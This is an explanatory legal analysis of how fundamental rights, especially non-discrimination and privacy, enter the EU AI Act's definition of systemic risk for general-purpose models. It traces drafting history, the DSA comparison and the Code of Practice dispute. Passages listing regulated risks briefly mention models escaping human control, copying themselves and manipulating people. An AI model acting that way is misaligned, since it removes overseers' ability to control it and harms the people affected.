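# Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act's concept of systemic risk

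## What the AI Act regulates and where models with systemic risk fit

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI products and their uses, but one chapter covers the large models underlying those products. A few articles in that chapter place extra duties on the companies that provide the most capable models, because these models may pose "systemic risk". The Act's definition of that term lists fundamental rights alongside public health, safety and public security. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that sets out how companies can meet the duties. Companies that sign it must examine four dangers for each of these models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code instead includes fundamental rights among five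 broad types of risk in which companies must look for further dangers.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, the duties of model companies have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. A company whose model was already on the market before August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned "nudification" tools and changed the Commission's role in codes of practice, but did not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 to 55.

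### Systems and models

Under the Act, an AI system is working software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Chatbots and tools that rank job applications are both AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is the component that produces the output in many such systems. Article 3, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *EU AI Act* (2024), describes it as a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. ChatGPT is a system, and the Act treats the model that generates its answers as a separate legal object. Other firms can build the same model into a legal research tool or a customer help desk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's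 Joint Research Centre, points out that the chapter on models applies to something as specific as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a version name that most ChatGPT users would not recognise.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by the risk of its use, and the rules for AI systems still work that way. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives four levels. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, such as CV sorting and credit scoring, which carry heavy requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties, and most other software is subject to none. A system's level depends largely on its intended purpose.

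The same general-purpose model can write a poem, screen a CV and debug code, so a scheme that sorts by intended purpose cannot classify it. In addition, a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model (the downstream provider) cannot meet its own duties without knowing the model's strengths and weaknesses, and often only the company that put the model on the market (the provider) can supply that information. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, therefore added a chapter on models during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities.

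Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers). Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly this much computation, so many models qualify. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Article 53 duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

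### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

Article 51 sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it changes as the field advances.

Capability is hard to measure, and some of it emerges only after release, so the lawmakers added a presumption. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the rule of thumb for counting as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the reasoning. It describes training computation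 as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the Act came into force. The total includes every step meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it a poor guide. In July 2026 it was still 10^25.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models and should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model reached the threshold.

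The second route is designation by the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the frontier models. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must weigh the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. Reach matters for rights because, as Röttger and colleagues argue, a model with a mild bias can do broad harm if enough people use it, even if it is far from the technical frontier. They consider it legally feasible to use reach in classification.

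### What Article 55 demands

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider has four further duties. *Article 55*, a page on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, sets them out in full. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or unlawful behaviour. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against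 cyberattack.

Two of these duties cover fundamental rights. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers them through the definition of systemic risk. The duty to report serious incidents covers them because Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Only the rights item lacks a qualifier such as "serious". However, the definition was written for AI systems, and Article 55 uses the term for models without adapting it, so it is somewhat unclear how far a model provider must trace a rights violation in someone else's product.

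Article 55 does not list the systemic risks or set a level at which a risk becomes acceptable. Article 56 requires the AI Office and the board of member-state representatives to aim for codes of practice that cover, among other things, the "type and nature" of those risks. The drafters of the Code therefore had to decide much that the lawmakers had left open.

### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

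The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is the EU's bill of rights. The EU institutions proclaimed it in 2000, and since December 2009 it has had the same legal force as the EU treaties. It binds the institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Most of its rights apply to companies indirectly, through legislation that turns them into concrete duties, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

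Four Charter rights come up often with AI models. Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data, and a model's training text may contain details about millions of people who never agreed to supply them. Article 21 forbids discrimination. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that reinforces gender stereotypes when users ask it for creative writing, which none of the high-risk categories covers. Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information, which a model can affect by slanting what its users read or by refusing lawful requests. Image generators also raise concerns about human dignity (Article 1) and the rights of the child (Article 24), both of which the legislators cited in 2026 when they banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

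Article 1 of the AI Act makes protection of these rights one of the law's aims. The Act is meant to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while strongly protecting health, safety and Charter rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The clause covers the harmful effects of "AI systems" and does not mention models. For the most capable models, protection of these rights therefore depends largely on the definition of systemic risk.

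### What a code of practice is in law

A code of practice under the AI Act is voluntary, and a provider that declines to sign breaks no law. The AI Office organises the drafting and may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society groups, academics and downstream providers "may support the process". The Code of July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns models with systemic risk.

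Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that Europe's standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. Only such a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", and only to the extent that it covers the duty in question. Commentators sometimes wrongly write that signing a code also brings this presumption. A presumption requires the authority to start from the position that the provider complies, whereas a signatory only has an accepted way of making its case. Providers that use neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

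The legislators confirmed this reading in 2026, when they stated in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, similarly state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Providers currently have no other way to get the presumption. The European Parliament briefing reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models. It also notes that the Commission presents the Code as a tool "comparable to harmonised standards", which may explain the confusion.

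Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), it assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The phrase "approved code of practice" still appears in Article 55(2) and on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which was consolidated after the change. Recital 41 describes providers as relying on codes "assessed as adequate", which suggests that "approved" should now be read that way.

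The Commission still promises signatories of the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and during the first year it undertook to treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. But Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate any systemic risk that meets the Act's definition, whether or not the Code lists it as one that every signatory must assess.

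### Two framings of AI harm

In the rights framing, harm from AI is a wrong done to people who hold legal rights. People who see AI this way ask who the victims are and what remedy they have. An applicant rejected by a biased tool has a complaint even if the tool treats everybody else fairly. Lawyers ask whether something has interfered with a right and, if so, whether the interference is justified. Under the Charter, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. The legislators applied that test to their own ban on non-consensual sexual images, which restricts free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explained in the recitals why they thought the ban passed.

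In the safety framing, harm from AI is a hazard to keep below a tolerable level. Article 3 of the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An engineer or risk manager estimates both, adds safeguards, and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Very severe outcomes matter even when they are unlikely, and the European Commission gives examples of such outcomes when it explains systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. Röttger and colleagues observe that experts disagree about how probable or severe these dangers are. They say the biases of widely used models are probably less severe, but are "almost certainly materialising right now".

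## How the legal definition of systemic risk came to include fundamental rights

### The wording of Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which AGORA reproduces in full, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on at least one of five interests: fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security and society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider of the model to the companies that build products on it and the organisations that use those products.

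Suppose a model rates job applications from women slightly lower than equally good ones from men. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so the harm affects one of the five interests. A provider could foresee it, and the definition does not require anyone to have suffered it yet. If many firms build recruitment tools on the same model, the bias spreads along the value chain. It is harder to show that the harm is "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, because older and weaker models are biased too, and lawyers disagree about whether such a harm can qualify. It is also harder to show that the bias has a significant impact on the Union market, as the definition requires.

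The market condition applies because the definition places negative effects on rights after the words "due to", as a possible cause of the market impact and an alternative to reach. On a literal reading, a provider that discovers its model violates rights still has to ask whether the violation significantly affects the market. A risk that significantly affects the market through its reach alone could also meet this part of the definition without harming any of the five interests.

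Some scholars read the sentence differently. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, treats a model's broad influence and its harm to the protected interests as two sources of the risk itself. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reduce the definition to three elements: a significant effect on an interest such as fundamental rights, a link to high-impact capabilities, and the ability to spread. They omit the market from that summary, but later in the paper they criticise the market condition as a real restriction and accept that "a separate market impact needs to be shown", a reading that fits the wording better.

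The reference to high-impact capabilities gives a provider little help in deciding what to look for. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, a model that has them counts as a systemic-risk model, and systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, considers the definitions tautological, and the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the definition of systemic risk "somewhat tautological". Hacker and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by arguing that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, since a model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. Even if they are right, only the list of five interests indicates what kind of harm the legislators had in mind. Without "fundamental rights" in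 that list, a provider could have argued that its assessment did not need to cover discrimination and privacy, except perhaps under "society as a whole".

### The market condition and the EU's power to legislate

The EU can make laws only where its treaties give it the power, and neither the treaties nor the Charter give it a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January containing the agreed text of the AI Act, cites two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data. Article 114, the basis for the rules on general-purpose models, allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works.

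Internal-market law addresses fundamental rights partly because member states might otherwise protect them separately. If each state responded to AI harms with its own restrictions, a company would face 27 sets of rules. The Act's first recital therefore presents the regulation as a way to secure the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders.

Hacker and colleagues suggest that the market condition in Article 3(65) may come from this legal basis, and they offer two interpretations of it. Under the narrow one, the "Union market" means economic or commercial interests. Large-scale discrimination would then count only through its economic effects, which may be "indirect or diffuse". They prefer a broad interpretation, in which the market is a space that law creates and regulates, and fundamental rights are part of its constitution. Serious harm to rights would then itself be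 harm to the market. They point out that the Act protects rights under Article 1 and regulates many activities that are not market transactions.

The broad interpretation gives the market condition very little effect, which counts against it because lawyers normally assume that every condition in a definition matters. But the narrow interpretation could exclude a grave and widespread violation of privacy merely because it had no measurable commercial effect, which is hard to reconcile with the aims in Article 1.

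Article 114 did not require the legislators to include the market condition. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has the same legal basis and also uses the concept of systemic risk, but it contains no such condition. Hacker and colleagues find this difference surprising. Successive drafts of the AI Act explain more specifically how the market came into the definition.

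### From the 2021 proposal to Parliament's text

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. A recital listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the makers of AI systems. According to Kutterer, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as image classifiers, and expected the maker of a high-risk product to get the information it needed from its suppliers. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, called the proposal's reliance on fixed use cases "too static for AI made in 2023".

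The Council's position developed under three successive six-month presidencies. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. In 2022 France proposed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems used for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept that idea but left the details for the Commission to decide later, which avoided a clash between governments. The Council adopted this version on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It would have protected fundamental rights against general-purpose AI only where someone used the AI for one of the listed high-risk purposes. Kutterer notes that a provider could have escaped regulation by excluding those uses in its terms of use.

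Parliament was slower and had time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 introduced a separate article for "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The article would have required providers to design and test these models to find and reduce foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Providers would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not mitigate.

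Parliament's text gave fundamental rights a stronger position than the final definition does. A foreseeable risk to rights was enough to trigger the duty, with no need to show an effect on the market or a connection with frontier capabilities, and the duty applied to foundation models of any size. Because the duty was so broad, it was also a heavy obligation for small companies. Kutterer reports that the rules caused disputes between the political parties, and that Parliament created inconsistencies by putting them in the part of the Act on high-risk uses.

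### How rights entered the definition in December 2023

The Council and Parliament negotiated the final law in five political meetings, known as trilogues, between June and December 2023. On 28 November, the Council's Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise for the last meeting in a note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The compromise had two tiers, with limited duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk.

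The note also defined systemic risk, without mentioning fundamental rights. The risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities and potentially cause serious harm to "products, capital and services" and to society in general. The draft listed public health, public policy and national security among the things at risk. This wording resembles the language of free-movement law, which lets goods, services and capital cross borders but allows governments to restrict them on grounds such as public policy and public health.

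A neighbouring definition in the November draft included a reason for having the category, which was that the outputs of a highly capable model "may not be known and understood" when its provider develops and releases it. The final Act has no such clause. Carey argues that systemic risk in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, and the clause supports that view. In late November the negotiators were describing a type of model whose effects they could not predict, and they had not yet settled which harms they feared.

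The same draft would have classified a model as having systemic risk if it had either high-impact capabilities or "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The draft already presumed such an impact once a model reached 10,000 business users.

The next surviving version is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name is dated 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. The market test had gone from the classification rules, although a cross-reference to it remained, and its wording had moved almost unchanged into the definition of systemic risk. The market condition therefore seems to have begun as a way to catch models with many business customers, and to have ended up in the definition when the negotiators stopped using it to classify models. This explains the odd wording better than Article 114 does. The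 number of business users survived as one of the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model.

The list of harms changed in the same eight days. The five interests now in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights, replaced products, capital, services, national security and public policy.

No public document attributes the words "fundamental rights" to a particular institution. The December text marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least one version in between. Kutterer, who worked from a leaked draft that the Spanish presidency distributed on 7 December, describes a mix of unpublished Commission proposals, proposals from the presidency, much of the substance of Parliament's position, the Council's structure, and elements of the EU's two recent platform laws. Parliament is the most likely source of the demand to include fundamental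 rights, since its June text protected rights against foundation models and the presidency's November draft did not. The Commission may have supplied the wording, which resembles that of the DSA.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. They also compromised on the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, setting it at 10^25 operations. The presidency's draft had set it at 10^26, and Parliament had wanted a figure below 10^25.

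### From "and with" to "or due to"

The sentence changed once more after the political agreement. The table compares the role of the market and of harm in the successive versions.

| Version | Impact on the market | Harm to protected interests | Rights listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A separate test for classifying models | Required | No |
| 6 December 2023 and 26 January 2024 | Required, through reach | Also required | Yes |
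| 13 March 2024 and the final Act | Required, through reach or through harm | One of two possible causes of the market impact | Yes |

The January 2024 text defined a systemic risk as having a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach, "and with" negative effects on one of the five interests. A provider would have had to find both the market impact and the negative effects. Parliament's position of 13 March 2024, which the Council of the European Union (2024) reproduced, has "or due to" instead of "and with". The final Act keeps this wording.

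This small edit affects rights in two opposite ways. Under the January text, a model that seriously harmed the rights of a small group could not have posed a systemic risk, because its market impact had to come from wide reach. Such a model can now pose one if the harm itself has a large enough effect on the market. But harm to a protected interest used to be a separate requirement, and it is now only one of two possible sources of market impact.

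By January the negotiators had settled every political issue, and the ambassadors were asked to endorse the text subject to revision by the lawyer-linguists, the officials who check the wording of EU laws. The change probably came from that revision. Another edit supports this. In the November draft, "its reach" clearly meant a model's reach, but when the phrase moved into the definition, "its" came to refer to the risk. The March version has "their reach", which refers to the models again. If so, nobody made a political decision to turn harm to rights into a cause of market impact.

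Parliament secured only part of its list of protected interests. According to the Council's January note to governments, democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection would appear in Article 1 as part of the Charter rights, but later references to risks would cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council wanted. The definition of systemic risk is somewhat broader, since it adds public security and society as a whole. A threat to elections could fall under either of these additions or under fundamental rights. The definition does not list the environment separately.

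### What the definition shares with the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not define the term, but Article 34 lists four categories, as Hacker and colleagues set out: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security; and harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

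The AI Act's wording resembles that of the DSA. The DSA requires platforms to consider "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on rights, and Article 3(65) of the AI Act adds only the word "reasonably". Both laws also treat private companies as capable of harming Charter rights, although the Charter is addressed to public bodies. Hacker and colleagues describe this assumption in the DSA as controversial. Kutterer also finds the laws similar in structure, because each places general duties on every provider and heavier ones on a small top tier.

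Rights have a more secure place in the DSA than in the AI Act. They form a separate category of risk, and a platform must assess negative effects on them without first establishing an effect on the market. The DSA also does not limit this duty to risks specific to the most advanced platforms, so a platform with an old and simple recommendation algorithm must still assess its effects on users' rights.

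The two laws also address different kinds of spread. Hacker and colleagues call the DSA's kind horizontal, because harmful content passes between the users of one service. The AI Act's kind is vertical, because a flaw in a model passes down into the products that other companies build on it. Vertical spread describes discrimination quite well, since a bias that a provider leaves in its model can reappear in recruitment, lending and customer service even though none of the product makers introduced it.

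Kutterer describes an attempt to measure when a risk becomes systemic under the DSA, in a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023. The study combines the severity of content with the size of its audience, so more dangerous content needs fewer viewers to pose a systemic risk, and mild content can pose one if its audience is very large. Article 3(65) allows a similar trade-off because a risk can qualify through either reach or negative effects, although nothing in the drafting history suggests that anyone intended this. Kutterer cautions that the method cannot apply directly to models, because their output, unlike a public post, is not directly accessible to everyone.

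The other main component of the definition, the link to high-impact capabilities, comes from the debate about dangerous frontier models and has little to do with platform law. Kutterer traces the computation threshold to proposals from AI governance researchers, including a July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations as a simple sign that a model might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The legislators adopted the method with a lower number, but did not explain whether "high-impact" capabilities are the same as dangerous ones. The definition therefore selects risks with a test from AI safety research and describes the harms partly with a list from platform law. Kutterer thinks time pressure, the argument over existential risk and the example of the DSA probably all shaped this result.

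### Recital 110 and the G7 code of conduct

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act describes the systemic risks that general-purpose models may pose, and it mentions discrimination and privacy. Recitals do not create duties, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles that do.

The recital's opening sentence gives examples that would fit easily in the DSA, such as negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The draft of 6 December also included "or otherwise harmful content", which the final text omits. The recital also lists "model fairness" among the factors that influence systemic risk, along with misuse, reliability, security and autonomy.

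A longer list follows, which the recital attributes to "international approaches". It begins with intentional misuse and failures of human control. After these come:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that use tools to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
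- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- events that set off a chain reaction.

The G7 governments had published much the same list on 30 October 2023 in a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the outcome of their Hiroshima Process. The code covers all seven of the bulleted dangers, often in very similar language. The G7 asked developers to "devote attention" to these dangers. The December draft of the recital used the same verb, but the final text has "pay attention". The recital's opening words on misuse and control closely follow the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries issued at an AI safety summit in Britain two days after the G7 code.

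Bias, discrimination and privacy therefore almost certainly entered this part of the recital alongside weapons and self-replicating models, as part of one international list. Governments outside the EU, including the United States and Japan, had already accepted this combination of rights harms and catastrophic hazards, so the EU's negotiators did not have to invent it. The G7 code, however, lists these items only as risks that developers should examine. It does not require them to affect a market or be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

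The recital gives somewhat firmer support to discrimination than to privacy. Its opening sentence directly names discriminatory content as a systemic risk. Privacy appears only in the international list, which reports what others have identified as deserving attention and links harm to privacy with "threats to democratic values and human rights". The list describes bias more broadly and extends it to "risks to individuals, communities or societies". The mention of individuals is hard to reconcile with the view that a systemic risk must by its nature be collective. But a recital cannot remove a condition from an article, so a risk on this list must still meet the requirements of Article 3(65).

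### The older meaning of the term in finance

Economists and financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" for decades before it appeared in laws on platforms and AI. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea to the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks brought down others. They trace the formal concept to the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with the breakdown of individual parts. After the 2008 financial crisis, Schwarcz described systemic risk as the risk that an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

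EU law adopted this meaning in 2010, in the regulation that created a board to oversee the financial system. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of "disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Under this definition, a failure of the financial system causes the harm to the market. Article 3(65) of the AI Act also refers to an effect on the internal market, but it does not identify a system whose failure would cause that effect.

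In finance, systemic risk comes mainly from the connections between institutions. An otherwise sound bank can fail because its debtors have failed. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake, because research on systemic risk has long concentrated on interactions rather than the properties of individual components. Carey similarly notes that financial systemic risk arises inside a network of institutions and markets, whereas many of the risks of general-purpose models, such as the erosion of democratic processes and the reinforcement of inequality, arise when a model interacts with the society around it.

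Carey also describes the systemic risks of AI models as speculative and diffuse, unlike the well-documented failures of finance. That is a fair description of self-replication, but less so of bias, which Röttger and colleagues think is almost certainly causing harm already.

Some of the financial meaning remains in the Act. The last item in Recital 110 is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The requirement that a risk can spread through the value chain also partly resembles finance, where many institutions may depend on the same asset. Hacker and colleagues describe an equivalent for discrimination, in which employers, lenders and content moderators all rely on one biased model and its errors can distort decisions across whole sectors at once. Under the older definitions, such a bias would become systemic only if it caused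 the institutions themselves to break down. Article 3(65) does not require a breakdown, so a bias that thousands of products inherit from one model can meet the requirement of spread even if every product works as its maker intended.

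## Whether discrimination and privacy harms are specific to the most capable models

Under the opening words of Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. This is a bigger obstacle to treating discrimination and privacy harms as systemic risks than the requirement of spread. In March 2025, the independent experts the Commission had appointed to draft the Code relied on those words when they removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that the experts had misread the Act.

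### The drafters' argument

The argument for leaving rights off the mandatory list has three steps:

1. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. Weaker models also discriminate, and they also expose personal data.
3. Discrimination and privacy harms are therefore not systemic risks, or at least not by default.

In a note to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters explained that they had sharpened the mandatory list to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Signatories had to select the four listed risks for every systemic-risk model, but any other risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to that model's high-impact capabilities. This second condition is slightly narrower than the Act's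 wording, which refers to the capabilities of general-purpose models as a class.

The premise about weaker models is only implied. The drafters wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed" by the rest of the Act and other EU laws, which is a separate argument. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) infer from the draft that the drafters did not count human rights risks among the main risks stemming from high-impact capabilities. All three criticize the draft, and Caroli helped write the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament.

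The drafters adopted the milder version of the conclusion. They described risks to fundamental rights as types of risk "from which systemic risks may arise", and a signatory still had to select any that met the two conditions. The critics therefore exaggerated a little when they called the assessment of rights optional. But in practice the signatory decided whether a risk met the conditions, and it could drop the risk if it concluded that weaker models posed the same one.

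When the Code was finished, its chairs gave the condition even more weight, calling it "the core component" of the definition of systemic risk in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Their immediate concern was the number of companies affected. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computation threshold within a few years. They therefore asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", which suggests that the Commission had not already said so clearly. The European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code also describe systemic risk as "specific to high-impact capabilities", but they repeat the Act's wording without explaining what "specific" means.

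### The lawmakers' objection

The eight negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, in March 2025. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, had steered the Act through Parliament as a rapporteur. Carme Artigas had led the negotiations for the Council during Spain's presidency. The other six had been shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups: Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the centre-right European People's Party, Petar Vitanov of the Social Democrats, Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens.

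They argued that capability determines which models the rules cover, not which risks a provider must assess. The rules cover a model if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it for its size, impact and reach. Its provider must then assess any systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to each of the five interests named in the definition. They thought the drafters had confused the test for models with the test for risks. They compared the Act with the DSA, which requires any large enough platform to assess its effects on rights, with no further test of significance.

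The wording of Article 3(65) counts against the eight negotiators. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 51 already uses those capabilities to select the models, so the definition's opening words would be redundant if capability had no other role. The negotiators' letter lists the five interests but does not discuss those opening words. Their comparison with the DSA also fails on this point, because the DSA contains no equivalent condition.

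The drafting history does not help the signatories much either. The condition was already in the Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023, and the negotiators kept it when they added fundamental rights to the definition a few days later. Parliament's position of June 2023 had no such limit, so Parliament seems to have accepted the limit in the final deal. The signatories insisted that nobody had intended to make the assessment of rights voluntary. They were in a position to know, but EU courts interpret a law from its wording, context and purpose, and generally give little weight to what negotiators say about it afterwards.

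The negotiators' reading has one strong argument in its favour, based on Article 51. This article lets the European Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the frontier models. Suppose the Commission designates an unremarkable but very popular model because of its impact. If only risks specific to frontier capabilities count, its provider has extra duties but hardly any risks to apply them to.

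Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues make a similar point about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the company's own figures, R1's training stayed below the computation threshold, but the Commission could still designate it by other criteria, such as its number of users. European data protection authorities had already begun to investigate it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue that DeepSeek could have signed the third draft of the Code and done nothing about bias or disinformation. R1 is an imperfect example because they also describe it as matching some of the most advanced models, so the Commission might have designated it for its capabilities. An older model with a huge number of users would be a better test. For such a model, the drafters' reading makes designation by impact almost pointless, which suggests that the legislators did not mean "specific" in its strictest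 sense.

### The case law on essential rules

The eight negotiators also made a constitutional argument, citing *Parliament v Council*, a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court held that the legislature must set the essential rules on a subject in the law itself and cannot delegate them. It annulled a Council decision on the surveillance of sea borders because the decision contained such rules. The negotiators argued that, by the same reasoning, neither the Commission nor the experts it appoints may use a code of practice to narrow a definition that Parliament and the Council have agreed on.

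The principle is well established, but it does not settle the dispute over the Code. If Article 3(65) already limits systemic risk to what is specific to frontier capabilities, the drafters were applying the legislature's decision. If it does not, they had no power to add the limit. The principle would also have barred the drafters from ignoring the words "specific to" in order to protect rights better. The Court was also dealing with a binding measure, whereas the drafters acknowledged in the preamble to the third draft that a gap in the Code does not release a provider from its duty to assess systemic risks.

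### What "specific to" can mean

The dispute is easier to resolve with a more moderate reading of the condition. "Specific to" could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, in which case a biased model from 2019 is enough to disqualify discrimination. It could also mean, more moderately, that the risk stems from advanced capabilities, even if weaker models pose a milder version of it. The 2019 model then proves little, and the relevant question is whether discrimination gets worse as models improve.

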